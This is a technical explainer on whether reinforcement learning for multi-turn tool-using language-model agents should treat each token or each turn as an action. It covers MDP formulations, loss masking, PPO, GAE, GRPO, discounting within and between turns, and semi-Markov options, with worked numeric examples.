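# Why treating each token as an action fails for language-model agents that use tools over many turns

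## What does it mean to treat each token as an action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own behavior. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it occasionally receives a numerical score for the result. Training makes behavior that led to high scores more likely and behavior that led to low scores less likely, without giving the system correct answers to copy.

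Developers apply reinforcement learning to a large language model after the model has learned to predict text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, divides the history of this training into three phases. In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly trained models to respond in ways people prefer. From 2023, they also trained models to reason through math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2024, they have increasingly trained agents, which are models that call tools. An agent searches the web, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and continues, often for dozens of rounds.

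A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the end of the text. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning to this process must decide what counts as one action, and they usually choose the single token. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the open-source training frameworks veRL and slime as token-level. Treating each token as an action is easy to defend when a model writes one answer to one question, but an agent may write hundreds of tokens before anything outside the model happens.

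### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward at each time step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the policy is the network, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$.

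A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The return from some point in it is the sum of the rewards from there on. Many methods multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number at most 1, once for every time step of delay. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define three further quantities from the return:

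- The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy.
- The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.
- The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

Suppose a model halfway through an algebra problem goes on to the right answer in 60 attempts out of 100, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The value at that point is 0.6. If one particular next line lifts the success rate to 80 in 100, that line has an advantage of 0.2. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters in the direction

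$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage at time step $t$. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The difficulty lies in the estimate. A long delay can separate an action from the reward it helped to earn, and many other actions fall in between. Working out which of them mattered is the problem of credit assignment.

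### One prompt, one answer

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a formal definition of the token-level MDP. The state is the prompt together with every token generated so far. The action is the next token, and the set of possible actions is the vocabulary. The transition is concatenation, so the next state is the current state with the new token at its end. A trajectory starts from a prompt and stops at a special end token. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$,

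$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

This description fits a single answer closely. Nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens, so the state and the action determine the next state. *RLHF Deciphered*, an introduction to training from human feedback, therefore writes the transition as a delta distribution, which puts probability 1 on one outcome. It covers only tasks with a single exchange between user and model (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). The state is also complete, because it is defined by the same text the model reads. The policy gradient needs the probability of each token given the text before it, which the network outputs directly.

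A single answer can also be described more coarsely, as one action. *CPGD* (2025) sets a response-level MDP beside the token-level one. In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the process ends after one step. This is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice, and receives a reward. Much practical training mixes the two descriptions. Rafailov and colleagues point out that classical training from human feedback scores the whole response, as in a bandit, but computes values and updates token by token. The mixture does little harm for a single answer, because both descriptions cover the same text and nothing happens between tokens that either would leave out.

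### When the environment answers back

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, and its procedure for generating a trajectory is typical of tool use. The model writes tokens, starting with reasoning, until it produces a marker that closes a search query or a final answer. If it has closed a query, the surrounding program extracts the query, sends it to the search engine, wraps the retrieved passages in their own markers and appends them to the text. The model then continues writing from the longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

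One pass through this loop produces a turn, which is one complete model response, including its reasoning and tool call. The environment does nothing until the turn ends. It then replies with an observation, a block of text that may be thousands of tokens long and that the model did not write. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of an agent model named ROME, abandons the token as the unit of action because "the vast majority of tokens have no external effect."

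When an agent uses tools, the text also no longer matches the state. An agent that works on a code repository learns what a file contains only when it prints the file, and an agent that queries a database sees only the results of its queries. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a true state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ that may leave out much of it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) uses the POMDP to distinguish agent training from earlier practice, which it describes as a single-step MDP. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) likewise formalizes tool-calling and coding tasks as POMDPs, with one reward at the end for success.

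Tool results can also vary by chance. A request to an outside service may time out, and a program with a race condition may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. To see what else could have happened after line three of a proof, a researcher can feed the first three lines back to the model and sample new continuations. To do the same after a coding agent's third command, the researcher must also restore the files, processes and services to their state at that point, because the text alone does not determine what the next command will return.

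Zhang sums up the contrast between the two kinds of training along these lines:

| | Reasoning training | Agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per trajectory | 1 | 10 to more than 100 |
| Tokens per trajectory | 500 to 30,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| What determines the next state | Usually the text so far | Often hidden conditions in the environment |
| Kinds of action | Tokens only | Plans, tool calls, messages |
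| Checks on intermediate steps | Often possible, as in mathematics | Rarely possible |

Zhang offers these as tendencies, and the survey's figures support that caution. Agents in two common test environments, a simulated household and a simulated web shop, produce trajectories of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, while a single response to a hard competition math problem can take 10,000 to 30,000. Because these ranges overlap, length alone cannot distinguish an agent. The household and shopping agents differ from the model solving a math problem because they receive replies from outside. Part of the environment's state is also hidden from them, but of the 42 credit-assignment methods that two researchers coded for the survey, only 10 had a mechanism that explicitly responds to partial observability.

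### The turn as the action

The turn-level MDP takes the whole turn as one action and lets the state change once per turn. The notation of Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, carries over with turns numbered from 1. A trajectory with $N$ turns is

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_N, a_N),$$

where $o_1$ is the task prompt, $a_n$ is the $n$-th turn and $o_{n+1}$ is the observation that follows it. The state at the start of turn $n$ is the history $h_n = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n)$. After the turn, the environment draws an observation from a distribution that depends on the history and the turn, and both join the history:

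$$o_{n+1} \sim P_{\text{env}}(\cdot \mid h_n, a_n), \qquad h_{n+1} = (h_n, a_n, o_{n+1}).$$

The history here stands in for the hidden state. The agent cannot know the contents of an unopened file, but everything it has done and read so far determines the probability of each possible reply. This satisfies the Markov condition, which is why researchers can still describe a problem with a hidden state as an MDP. The substitution requires the full history, but some agents shorten or rewrite their context as they go.

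The model does not need a new way to generate text. A turn $a_n$ consists of tokens $a_{n,1}, \dots, a_{n,L_n}$, and its probability is the product of theirs:

$$\pi_\theta(a_n \mid h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{L_n} \pi_\theta(a_{n,i} \mid h_n, a_{n,1}, \dots, a_{n,i-1}).$$

The same network is therefore the policy in both decision processes. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) built an early training method on this fact by placing one process inside the other. In its example of a web-shopping agent, the state of the outer process is the record of pages visited, the action is a complete command to search for a black queen-sized bed, and the shop's response produces the next state. In the inner process, the same command is a series of smaller actions, such as the word "search", an opening bracket and the word "queen".

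Authors use different names for this unit. Zhou and colleagues call it an utterance, Cheng and colleagues a step, and *Let It Flow* a chunk, which ends in a tool call or in the completion of the task. They also differ slightly on what the unit includes. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* limits the action to the part that the environment executes, separate from the reasoning. Most turn-level methods include the reasoning, since the model generated it and training must update it too.

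### A coding agent in numbers

Suppose an agent receives a bug report and access to a code repository. It works for 20 turns and generates 500 tokens in each. After every turn but the last, a tool returns 1,500 tokens, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test. When the agent finishes, a test suite runs, and the trajectory receives its only reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

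The agent has generated 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens and read 19 × 1,500 = 28,500 tokens of observations. Excluding the prompt, the final text is 38,500 tokens long. This is a small task by the standards of the field. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, Zhang gives ranges of 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens.

| | Token-level MDP | Turn-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
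| Decisions in the trajectory | 10,000 | 20 |
| Transitions that add only one generated token | 9,980 | 0 |
| Transitions that also add a tool result | 19 | 19 |
| Transitions that end the trajectory | 1 | 1 |
| Later decisions between the first one and the reward | 9,999 | 19 |

The token-level column contains two kinds of transition. In 9,980 cases the state grows by one token, as it does in a single answer. In 19 cases it grows by 1,501 tokens at once, 1,500 of which come from a process the model does not control. In the turn-level column, every transition before the last has the same form, a turn followed by an observation.

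Treating each turn as an action reduces the number of decisions but gives each one far more options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token-level decision has 100,000 options. A turn of 500 tokens has $100{,}000^{500}$ options, which is a 1 followed by 2,500 zeros. Zhou and colleagues identify the size of this set as an obstacle for methods that must search for the best action in each state. Policy-gradient methods avoid the search because they only need to sample a turn and compute its probability with the product formula above.

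### The loss mask

Most agent training began from code written for single answers, and that code expects one long sequence of tokens in which each token is an action. An agent's trajectory is also one long sequence of tokens, but tools wrote part of it. The common remedy is a loss mask. It assigns every token a number $m_t$, equal to 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the token belongs to an observation. If $\ell_t$ is the quantity that the training method would compute for token $t$, the masked objective is

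$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t\, \ell_t .$$

In the coding example, the mask keeps 10,000 of the 38,500 tokens, or about 26 percent. The observations stay in the context, and the model reads them when it writes later turns, but the update does not train the model to predict them. Without the mask, training on a successful trajectory would raise the probability the model assigns to file contents and test output, as though the model had chosen them. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to both the main objective and the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

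The reasoning behind the mask is clearer than its practical effect. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which describes training with a simulated search engine, compares training with and without the mask on a model with 3 billion parameters. The average score across seven question-answering benchmarks was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. Without the mask, scores were lower on five benchmarks and the same on the other two. This 1.5-point difference is modest and comes from one small model, though the reward during training was also substantially lower without the mask and the runs were less stable.

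Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, call masking the straightforward extension of single-turn code to many turns. But the mask only determines which tokens receive an update. Each time step is still one token long, and the mask does not determine how large each token's advantage should be. Cheng and colleagues make this explicit in their version of the masked objective, where the advantage may vary from token to token or be the same across a whole turn.

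### PPO, GAE and GRPO

Three algorithms recur throughout the literature on agent training. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it so that a program could reuse each batch of trajectories for several updates. After the first of those updates the current policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the gap with the importance ratio,

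$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which starts at 1, and maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

The clip function keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy sampled a token with probability 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases in its probability at 0.12, and if the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. The minimum preserves the gradient that corrects the probability when an update has moved it the wrong way.

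Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, using policy networks with two layers of 64 units each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, and the same objective without any limit scored −0.39. The experiment shows that some limit helps, but it doesn't show whether the limit should apply to each token or to each 500-token turn. In the coding example, PPO would clip 10,000 ratios under the token-level MDP and 20 under the turn-level MDP, where each ratio is the product of 500 token ratios.

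PPO needs an advantage estimate, and it usually gets one from generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed in 2015. GAE relies on a critic, a second learned model that predicts the value of each state. From two successive predictions it computes a residual,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which measures how much better or worse things went over one time step than the critic expected. The advantage estimate adds up this residual and all later ones with shrinking weights:

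$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The trace parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later residuals. Suppose that, at the turn level with $\gamma = 1$, the critic predicts a 30 percent chance of success when the coding agent starts turn 5. The agent runs a test whose output reveals the cause of the bug, and the prediction rises to 50 percent at the start of turn 6. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of turn 5 is the single residual, 0.20. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at the start of turn 5, which is 0.70 if the tests eventually pass and −0.30 if they fail.

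The low setting relies on the critic, so the critic's errors carry over into the estimate, while the high setting relies on the outcome, which is also affected by chance in all 15 remaining turns. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces a systematic error only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 introduces one even with a perfect critic. Both parameters apply once per time step, so the same setting shrinks a distant reward far more over 9,999 tokens than over 19 turns.

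Li and colleagues run GAE at both the token level and the turn level. The token-level version uses the critic's prediction at every token. The turn-level version uses only the prediction at the end of each observation, just before the model begins to write, and applies the resulting advantage to the whole turn. Both versions take the same amount of computation because the networks process the same text.

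Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced it, gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to learn an accurate value for every token before. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of response $j$ is

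$$\hat A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token in the response receives it. Some variants leave out the division, which Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, identify as a source of bias.

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to mathematical answers of at most 1,024 tokens, with 64 samples per question. If we apply GRPO to the coding agent with a group of eight attempts and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each trajectory has 10,000 generated tokens, and every one of them gets an advantage of about 1.73 if the attempt passes or about −0.58 if it fails. A test run that located the bug in turn 5 therefore gets the same credit as a mistyped file name in turn 6 of the same trajectory.

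GRPO assigns credit to the trajectory as a whole but treats each token as an action when it limits the update, computing and clipping a separate importance ratio for each one. "Token-level" can therefore describe how a method assigns credit, how it limits updates, or both, and a method can change one without changing the other.

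## Is the token-level formulation wrong, or only harder to learn from?

Researchers who object to token-level training for agents complain that it optimizes the wrong objective or that it optimizes the right one from poor estimates, and sometimes make both complaints in the same sentence. More data and better estimates would help only with the second problem. To separate the two, it helps to start with what the token-level and turn-level descriptions have in common, which is more than the contrast between 10,000 decisions and 20 suggests.

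### The same gradient from either unit

Suppose a trajectory earns a single reward, $R(\tau)$, when it ends, and the method applies no discount. Under either description the objective is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the task prompt times the probabilities of all the turns and all the observations:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(o_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(a_n\mid h_n)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}P_{\text{env}}(o_{n+1}\mid h_n,a_n).$$

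Because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm turns the products into sums. The terms for the prompt and the environment do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish. Only the turns remain, and the chain rule of probability splits each turn into its tokens:

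$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid h_n)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{L_n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{n,i}\mid h_n,a_{n,<i})\Big],$$

where $a_{n,<i}$ stands for the tokens of turn $n$ before the $i$-th. The first expression is the policy gradient with turns as actions, and the second is the policy gradient with tokens as actions. For the coding agent, one has 20 terms and the other 10,000, but they add up to the same vector.

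*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the corresponding point about a single answer, where the transition rule contributes nothing to the gradient because it does not depend on the model's parameters. The token-level gradient is still exact when the transition is random, as with a search engine that may return different passages each time. The derivation also justifies masking observation tokens out of the loss, since they have no term in the sum.

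Ren and colleagues prove the equivalence provided that the recorded tokens reproduce each turn exactly, both descriptions use the same reward and stopping rule, and the discount factor is 1. Turns may differ in length, because the decision to end a turn is one of the factors in the product. GRPO replaces $R(\tau)$ with a trajectory-level advantage, but the identity still holds because every term has the same multiplier.

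The choice of unit can therefore affect training only where a method departs from this calculation:

- through discounting and value estimation, because a discount counts time steps and a critic makes its predictions at particular steps;
- through importance ratios and the weighting of the loss;
- through the construction of the state on which the model and the critic depend.

Token-level values would cause no trouble if they were exact. Ren and colleagues show that the exact advantages of the tokens in a turn add up to the exact advantage of the turn. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.30 when a turn begins, 0.42 once the model has settled on the right file in its reasoning, and 0.50 once it has completed the command that opens the file. The advantages of the tokens up to the choice of file sum to 0.12, those of the later tokens sum to 0.08, and the advantage of the turn is 0.20. Exact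 token-level values therefore contain all the information in the turn-level values and also show where in the turn the chance of success improved.

In practice a critic has to learn these values, and its errors inside a turn can make training favor the worse choice. Ren and colleagues construct a turn of four tokens in which the first token determines whether the expected reward is 0.55 or 0.45, and the other three are fixed. Their critic is exact at the turn's boundaries, but after the first token it predicts 0.35 for the better choice and 0.65 for the worse. Turn-level GAE doesn't use these predictions, so it gives the better choice its correct advantage of 0.05. Token-level GAE with a trace parameter of 0.8 gives it about −0.048, so training makes the better choice less likely. The objective is the same in both cases, and with a trace parameter of 1 the errors inside the turn cancel. They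 chose the errors to produce this reversal, so the example shows that it can happen, but not how often.

Importance ratios create another kind of difference between the turn-level and token-level objectives. At the policy that generated the data, every ratio equals 1, and the two objectives have the same gradient if every token in a turn receives the turn's advantage. After an update they can diverge. Suppose a turn has two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B, and the advantage is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. An update that raises the probability of A to 0.6 for both tokens raises the chance of a match from 50 to 52 percent. The turn-level objective rises by 0.04, but the token-level objective doesn't change, because neither token alone predicts whether the two match. The example adapts one that Ren and colleagues use to show that the terms missing from the token-level objective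 need not cancel on average.

Weighting can break the identity even before the first update, because the identity requires an unweighted sum over tokens. If a program divides each turn's contribution by the turn's length, a token in a 50-token turn counts ten times as much as a token in a 500-token turn.

### What a discount counts

A discount factor below 1 changes the objective itself, because the two descriptions count time differently. In the coding example, 9,999 tokens follow the first token and 19 turns follow the first turn. With a discount of 0.999 per token, the fraction of the final reward that reaches the first token is

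$$0.999^{9{,}999} \approx 0.00005,$$

and with a discount of 0.99 per turn, the fraction that reaches the first turn is

$$0.99^{19} \approx 0.83.$$

A per-token discount of 0.999 gives the last token of a 10,000-token episode about 22,000 times the weight of the first. Over a single 500-token turn, it has the same effect as a per-turn discount of 0.61. An agent trained this way would receive almost no signal about its early decisions, such as which part of the repository to search.

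Token-level methods often avoid the problem by not discounting at all. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating state values, sets the discount to 1 and gives a reward only when the text ends. *ShiQ* (2025), which adapts value-based reinforcement learning to language models, explains that this is safe because the number of steps is finite. In a process that might never end, a discount below 1 keeps the sum of future rewards from growing without limit. Agents stop at a maximum number of turns or tokens, so they don't need a discount below 1 for that purpose.

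Some researchers discount tokens on purpose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the discount factor is the setting that determines how strongly training favors concise responses. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used it to shorten the reasoning of models that solve math problems. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $L$ tokens on average when it succeeds, they show that the discounted objective is approximately

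$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

when $\gamma$ is close to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the success rate dominates the comparison between policies, and length decides between policies that succeed equally often. They prove that, for any finite set of policies, some threshold below 1 exists above which the best discounted policy also has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. Below the threshold, training may prefer a policy that is quicker and less often right.

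In their experiments with GRPO on GSM8K, MATH and other math benchmarks, discounting made responses substantially shorter on average without changing first-attempt accuracy. They applied the discount only to reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. They also gave the discounted runs more attempts per question so that each method processed a comparable number of tokens, and the extra attempts may have helped preserve accuracy.

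A discount of $\gamma = 0.999$ is not close enough to 1 for the coding agent's long trajectory. A policy that always fixes the bug with 10,000 tokens has a discounted value of about 0.000045. A policy that uses 5,000 tokens and fixes the bug in 1 attempt out of 100 has a value of about 0.000067, so the discounted objective ranks it higher. To leave 90 percent of the reward at the first of 10,000 tokens, the discount would have to be about 0.99999. A per-token discount is a legitimate way to penalize length, but a value that suits a short answer can be far too low for an agent.

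### Separate discounts within and between turns

Developers may still want an agent to finish in fewer tool calls, and a discount is a simple way to express that. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains what goes wrong when such a discount applies at every token, and how to avoid the problem while still treating each token as an action. The paper uses one discount factor, $\gamma_w$, between neighboring tokens of the same turn, and another, $\gamma_a$, between the last token of a turn and the first token of the next.

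Let $r_n$ be the reward that follows turn $n$, and let $Q^*$ be the value of the next turn under the best policy. In a correct decomposition, every token on the way to the best turn should have the same value as the turn itself, because choosing the token is just part of choosing the turn. With a discount at every token, the value of token $i$ falls short of that by

$$D_{n,i} = \big(1-\gamma_w^{\,L_n-i}\big)\,r_n + \gamma_a\big(1-\gamma_w^{\,L_n+L_{n+1}-i-1}\big)\max_{a_{n+1}}Q^*(h_{n+1},a_{n+1}).$$

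The first term is the loss on the immediate reward, which is $L_n - i$ tokens away. The second is the loss on later rewards, which are also discounted over the tokens of the next turn. Both terms are zero when $\gamma_w = 1$, whatever the value of $\gamma_a$.

When $\gamma_w$ is below 1, the shortfall grows with the length of the turn. At $\gamma_w = 0.95$, the first token of a 10-token action keeps 63 percent of the reward that follows. The first token of a 128-token action keeps about 0.15 percent, and the first token of a 500-token turn keeps less than one part in 100 billion. The discount in effect assumes that later words matter more than earlier ones, which Wen and colleagues call unrealistic for language. The assumption fits tool calls especially poorly because the tool's name usually comes before its arguments.

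They fix this by setting $\gamma_w$ to 1 and leaving $\gamma_a$ below 1, and they prove that the token values then agree with the turn values. They call PPO with this rule Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD). The critic still predicts a value for every token, and PPO still clips a ratio for each one. The only change is that discounting applies once per turn.

The experiments come from an earlier period of agent training. Wen and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, in a simulated kitchen and a simulated household. In each state, the agent chose from about ten actions of 5 to 10 tokens each. They also trained CodeLLaMA-7B, a related model for programming, to write and debug data-science code in actions of up to 128 tokens. They compared POAD with a naive token-level version of PPO, which applied the same discount at every token. In the kitchen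 and household, they also compared it with TWOSOME, which updates each action as a whole.

On the kitchen and household tasks, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and did at least as well by the end of training. The naive version did worse than POAD, and the gap was consistently larger on the coding tasks, where actions were much longer. When $\gamma_a$ was held at 0.95 on a food-preparation task and $\gamma_w$ was lowered from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the naive version fell further behind POAD with each reduction, as the formula predicts.

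Wen and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of removing the discount everywhere. Both POAD and TWOSOME performed much worse with $\gamma_a = 1$ than with 0.95, and the researchers conclude that an agent needs a discount between actions but not within them. It is uncertain whether this holds in other settings. The agent received a reward only for finishing the task, and the measure of return used on related tasks was higher when the agent finished in fewer steps. An undiscounted objective gives no extra reward for finishing early, so a lower score on that measure is to be expected. Ren and colleagues later trained agents for search and office automation with a discount of 1 throughout, and their token-level PPO baseline still improved greatly on the untrained models.

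The generalization test also makes the practical harm look smaller. Wen and colleagues gave the trained agents six variations on the food task, such as heating a pizza or doing the laundry. The naive version, POAD and TWOSOME all completed every variation within 50 steps in every trial. The naive version's returns were lower than POAD's on five of the six variations, mostly by a few hundredths, and higher on the sixth. With actions this short, the wrong discount slowed the agent somewhat but did not make it fail.

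Wen and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against applying a single discount to every token, but not against treating each token as an action, since POAD is a token-level method and learned faster than the action-level one.

### Turns as options

Reinforcement learning had a theory of actions with different durations well before language models. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls such an action an option. An option has a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy that selects the smaller actions within it, and a condition that determines when it ends. The paper's examples range from picking up an object to traveling to a distant city, and an ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

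They prove that an MDP in which the agent chooses only among options, and carries each one through to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. In such a process the time between decisions can vary. If option $o$ starts in state $s_t$ and lasts $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q(s_t,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}+\gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

The important difference from an ordinary MDP is the exponent in $\gamma^k$, which makes a long option discount what follows it more than a short one does.

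A turn fits the definition of an option if each possible complete text counts as one. The agent can start the option whenever the model is about to write, its internal policy produces the given tokens in order, and it ends with the token that closes the turn. Sutton and colleagues note that such a fixed sequence of actions is a classical macro. The token-level MDP with a discount $\gamma$ below 1 then becomes a semi-Markov process in which turn $n$ has the discount $\gamma^{L_n}$.

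The turn-level MDP makes a different choice, counting each turn as one step regardless of its length. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) writes its objective this way, with a factor of $\gamma^t$ in which $t$ is the number of turns, and places a token-level MDP inside each turn. The developers of the agent model ROME likewise compute returns by chunk. When the discount is 1 this is only a matter of bookkeeping. When it is below 1, the two conventions can rank the same pair of strategies in opposite orders. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug either by thinking at length before a few tool calls or by making many quick ones:

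| | Few long turns | Many short turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10 | 20 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,000 | 250 |
| Total tokens | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Reward discounted to the start, 0.9999 per token | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Reward discounted to the start, 0.99 per turn | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The per-token discount favors the second strategy because it generates half as much text, while the per-turn discount favors the first because it makes half as many calls. The per-token discount is more accurate if generating text takes most of the time or money, and the per-turn discount is more accurate if each call runs a slow test suite or charges a fee. Neither discount is based on elapsed time, although the semi-Markov framework allows durations of any real length and could in principle count seconds.

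Sutton and colleagues also point out that adding options to an MDP does not change the best achievable value, because the agent could always have reproduced an option one action at a time. But options can change how fast the agent learns. In their main example, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. When the planning algorithm used only single steps, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per iteration. When it used eight options that lead to the hallways, every state had an accurate value after two iterations. Learning by trial and error was also faster, even on the first attempt.

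But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it reliably, because each ended in a doorway. An agent restricted to those options did worse in the long run than one that could also take single steps. The turn-level MDP does not have this problem, because its actions include every text the model could write. But having so many actions also removes an advantage of the grid example, where the agent chose between two hallway options in most states and tried each many times. A language model will rarely write the same 500-token turn twice.

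Splitting large actions into small ones also works. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) replace each action with a code of $d$ symbols, which the agent chooses one at a time. A buffer between the agent and the environment holds the symbols until the code is complete, and returns zero reward in the meantime, much as a program collects a model's tokens and executes the tool call only at the end. They prove that a nearly optimal policy for the new process is also nearly optimal for the original one.

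Their codes all have the same length $d$, so a per-symbol discount of $\gamma^{1/d}$ would reproduce the original discount. For turns of 500 tokens and a per-turn discount of 0.99, the per-token discount would be about 0.99998. Real turns vary from a few tokens to thousands, so no single per-token discount can match a constant per-turn discount. Applying the whole discount at the boundary, as POAD does, works for turns of any length.

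### Are agent trajectories non-Markovian?

A developer can change an algorithm's discount and critic. A more fundamental objection would be that an agent's tokens do not form an MDP. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes agent trajectories as "long and non-Markovian in token level" and links this to high variance in token-level credit assignment. If this description were correct, the problem would be serious, because value functions and the residuals in GAE rely on the state to determine the probabilities of what comes next.

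The token-level formulation is correct because its state contains all the text so far, including the unfinished turn, which makes the process Markov by construction. Within a turn, each transition works as it does in a single answer. When a token ends the turn, the state and that token together contain $h_n$ and $a_n$, and the probability of each observation depends only on those two.

Hu and colleagues point out that state transitions become non-deterministic once a token-level method appends environmental feedback to the text. But the Markov property does not require determinism, and even dice games can satisfy it. Li and colleagues argue that the sudden jumps in the state between turns add noise to the critic's training. This is a reason to expect poor value estimates, but it does not change how the process is defined.

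The claim would be true if the state left out the unfinished turn. Majeed and Hutter give the example of an agent that selects one of four actions through two binary choices. After the first choice, the environment has not yet responded, so the latest observation is unchanged. If that observation were the whole state, the effect of the second choice would depend on something the state omits. They restore the Markov property by adding the partial choice to the state. Sutton and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot arm passes through the same position while picking up an object and while putting one down, and the right movement depends on which of the two it is doing. For a language model, the partial choice is the unfinished turn, which is always in its context.

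Hidden conditions in the environment do not make the token-level formulation wrong either. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents over many turns, models its tasks as POMDPs. In such a task, two attempts may have identical histories even though a remote service is about to fail in only one of them. The history does not reveal the hidden fact, but it still determines the probability of each possible reply. Because the history includes all the agent's actions, that probability stays the same when training changes the policy.

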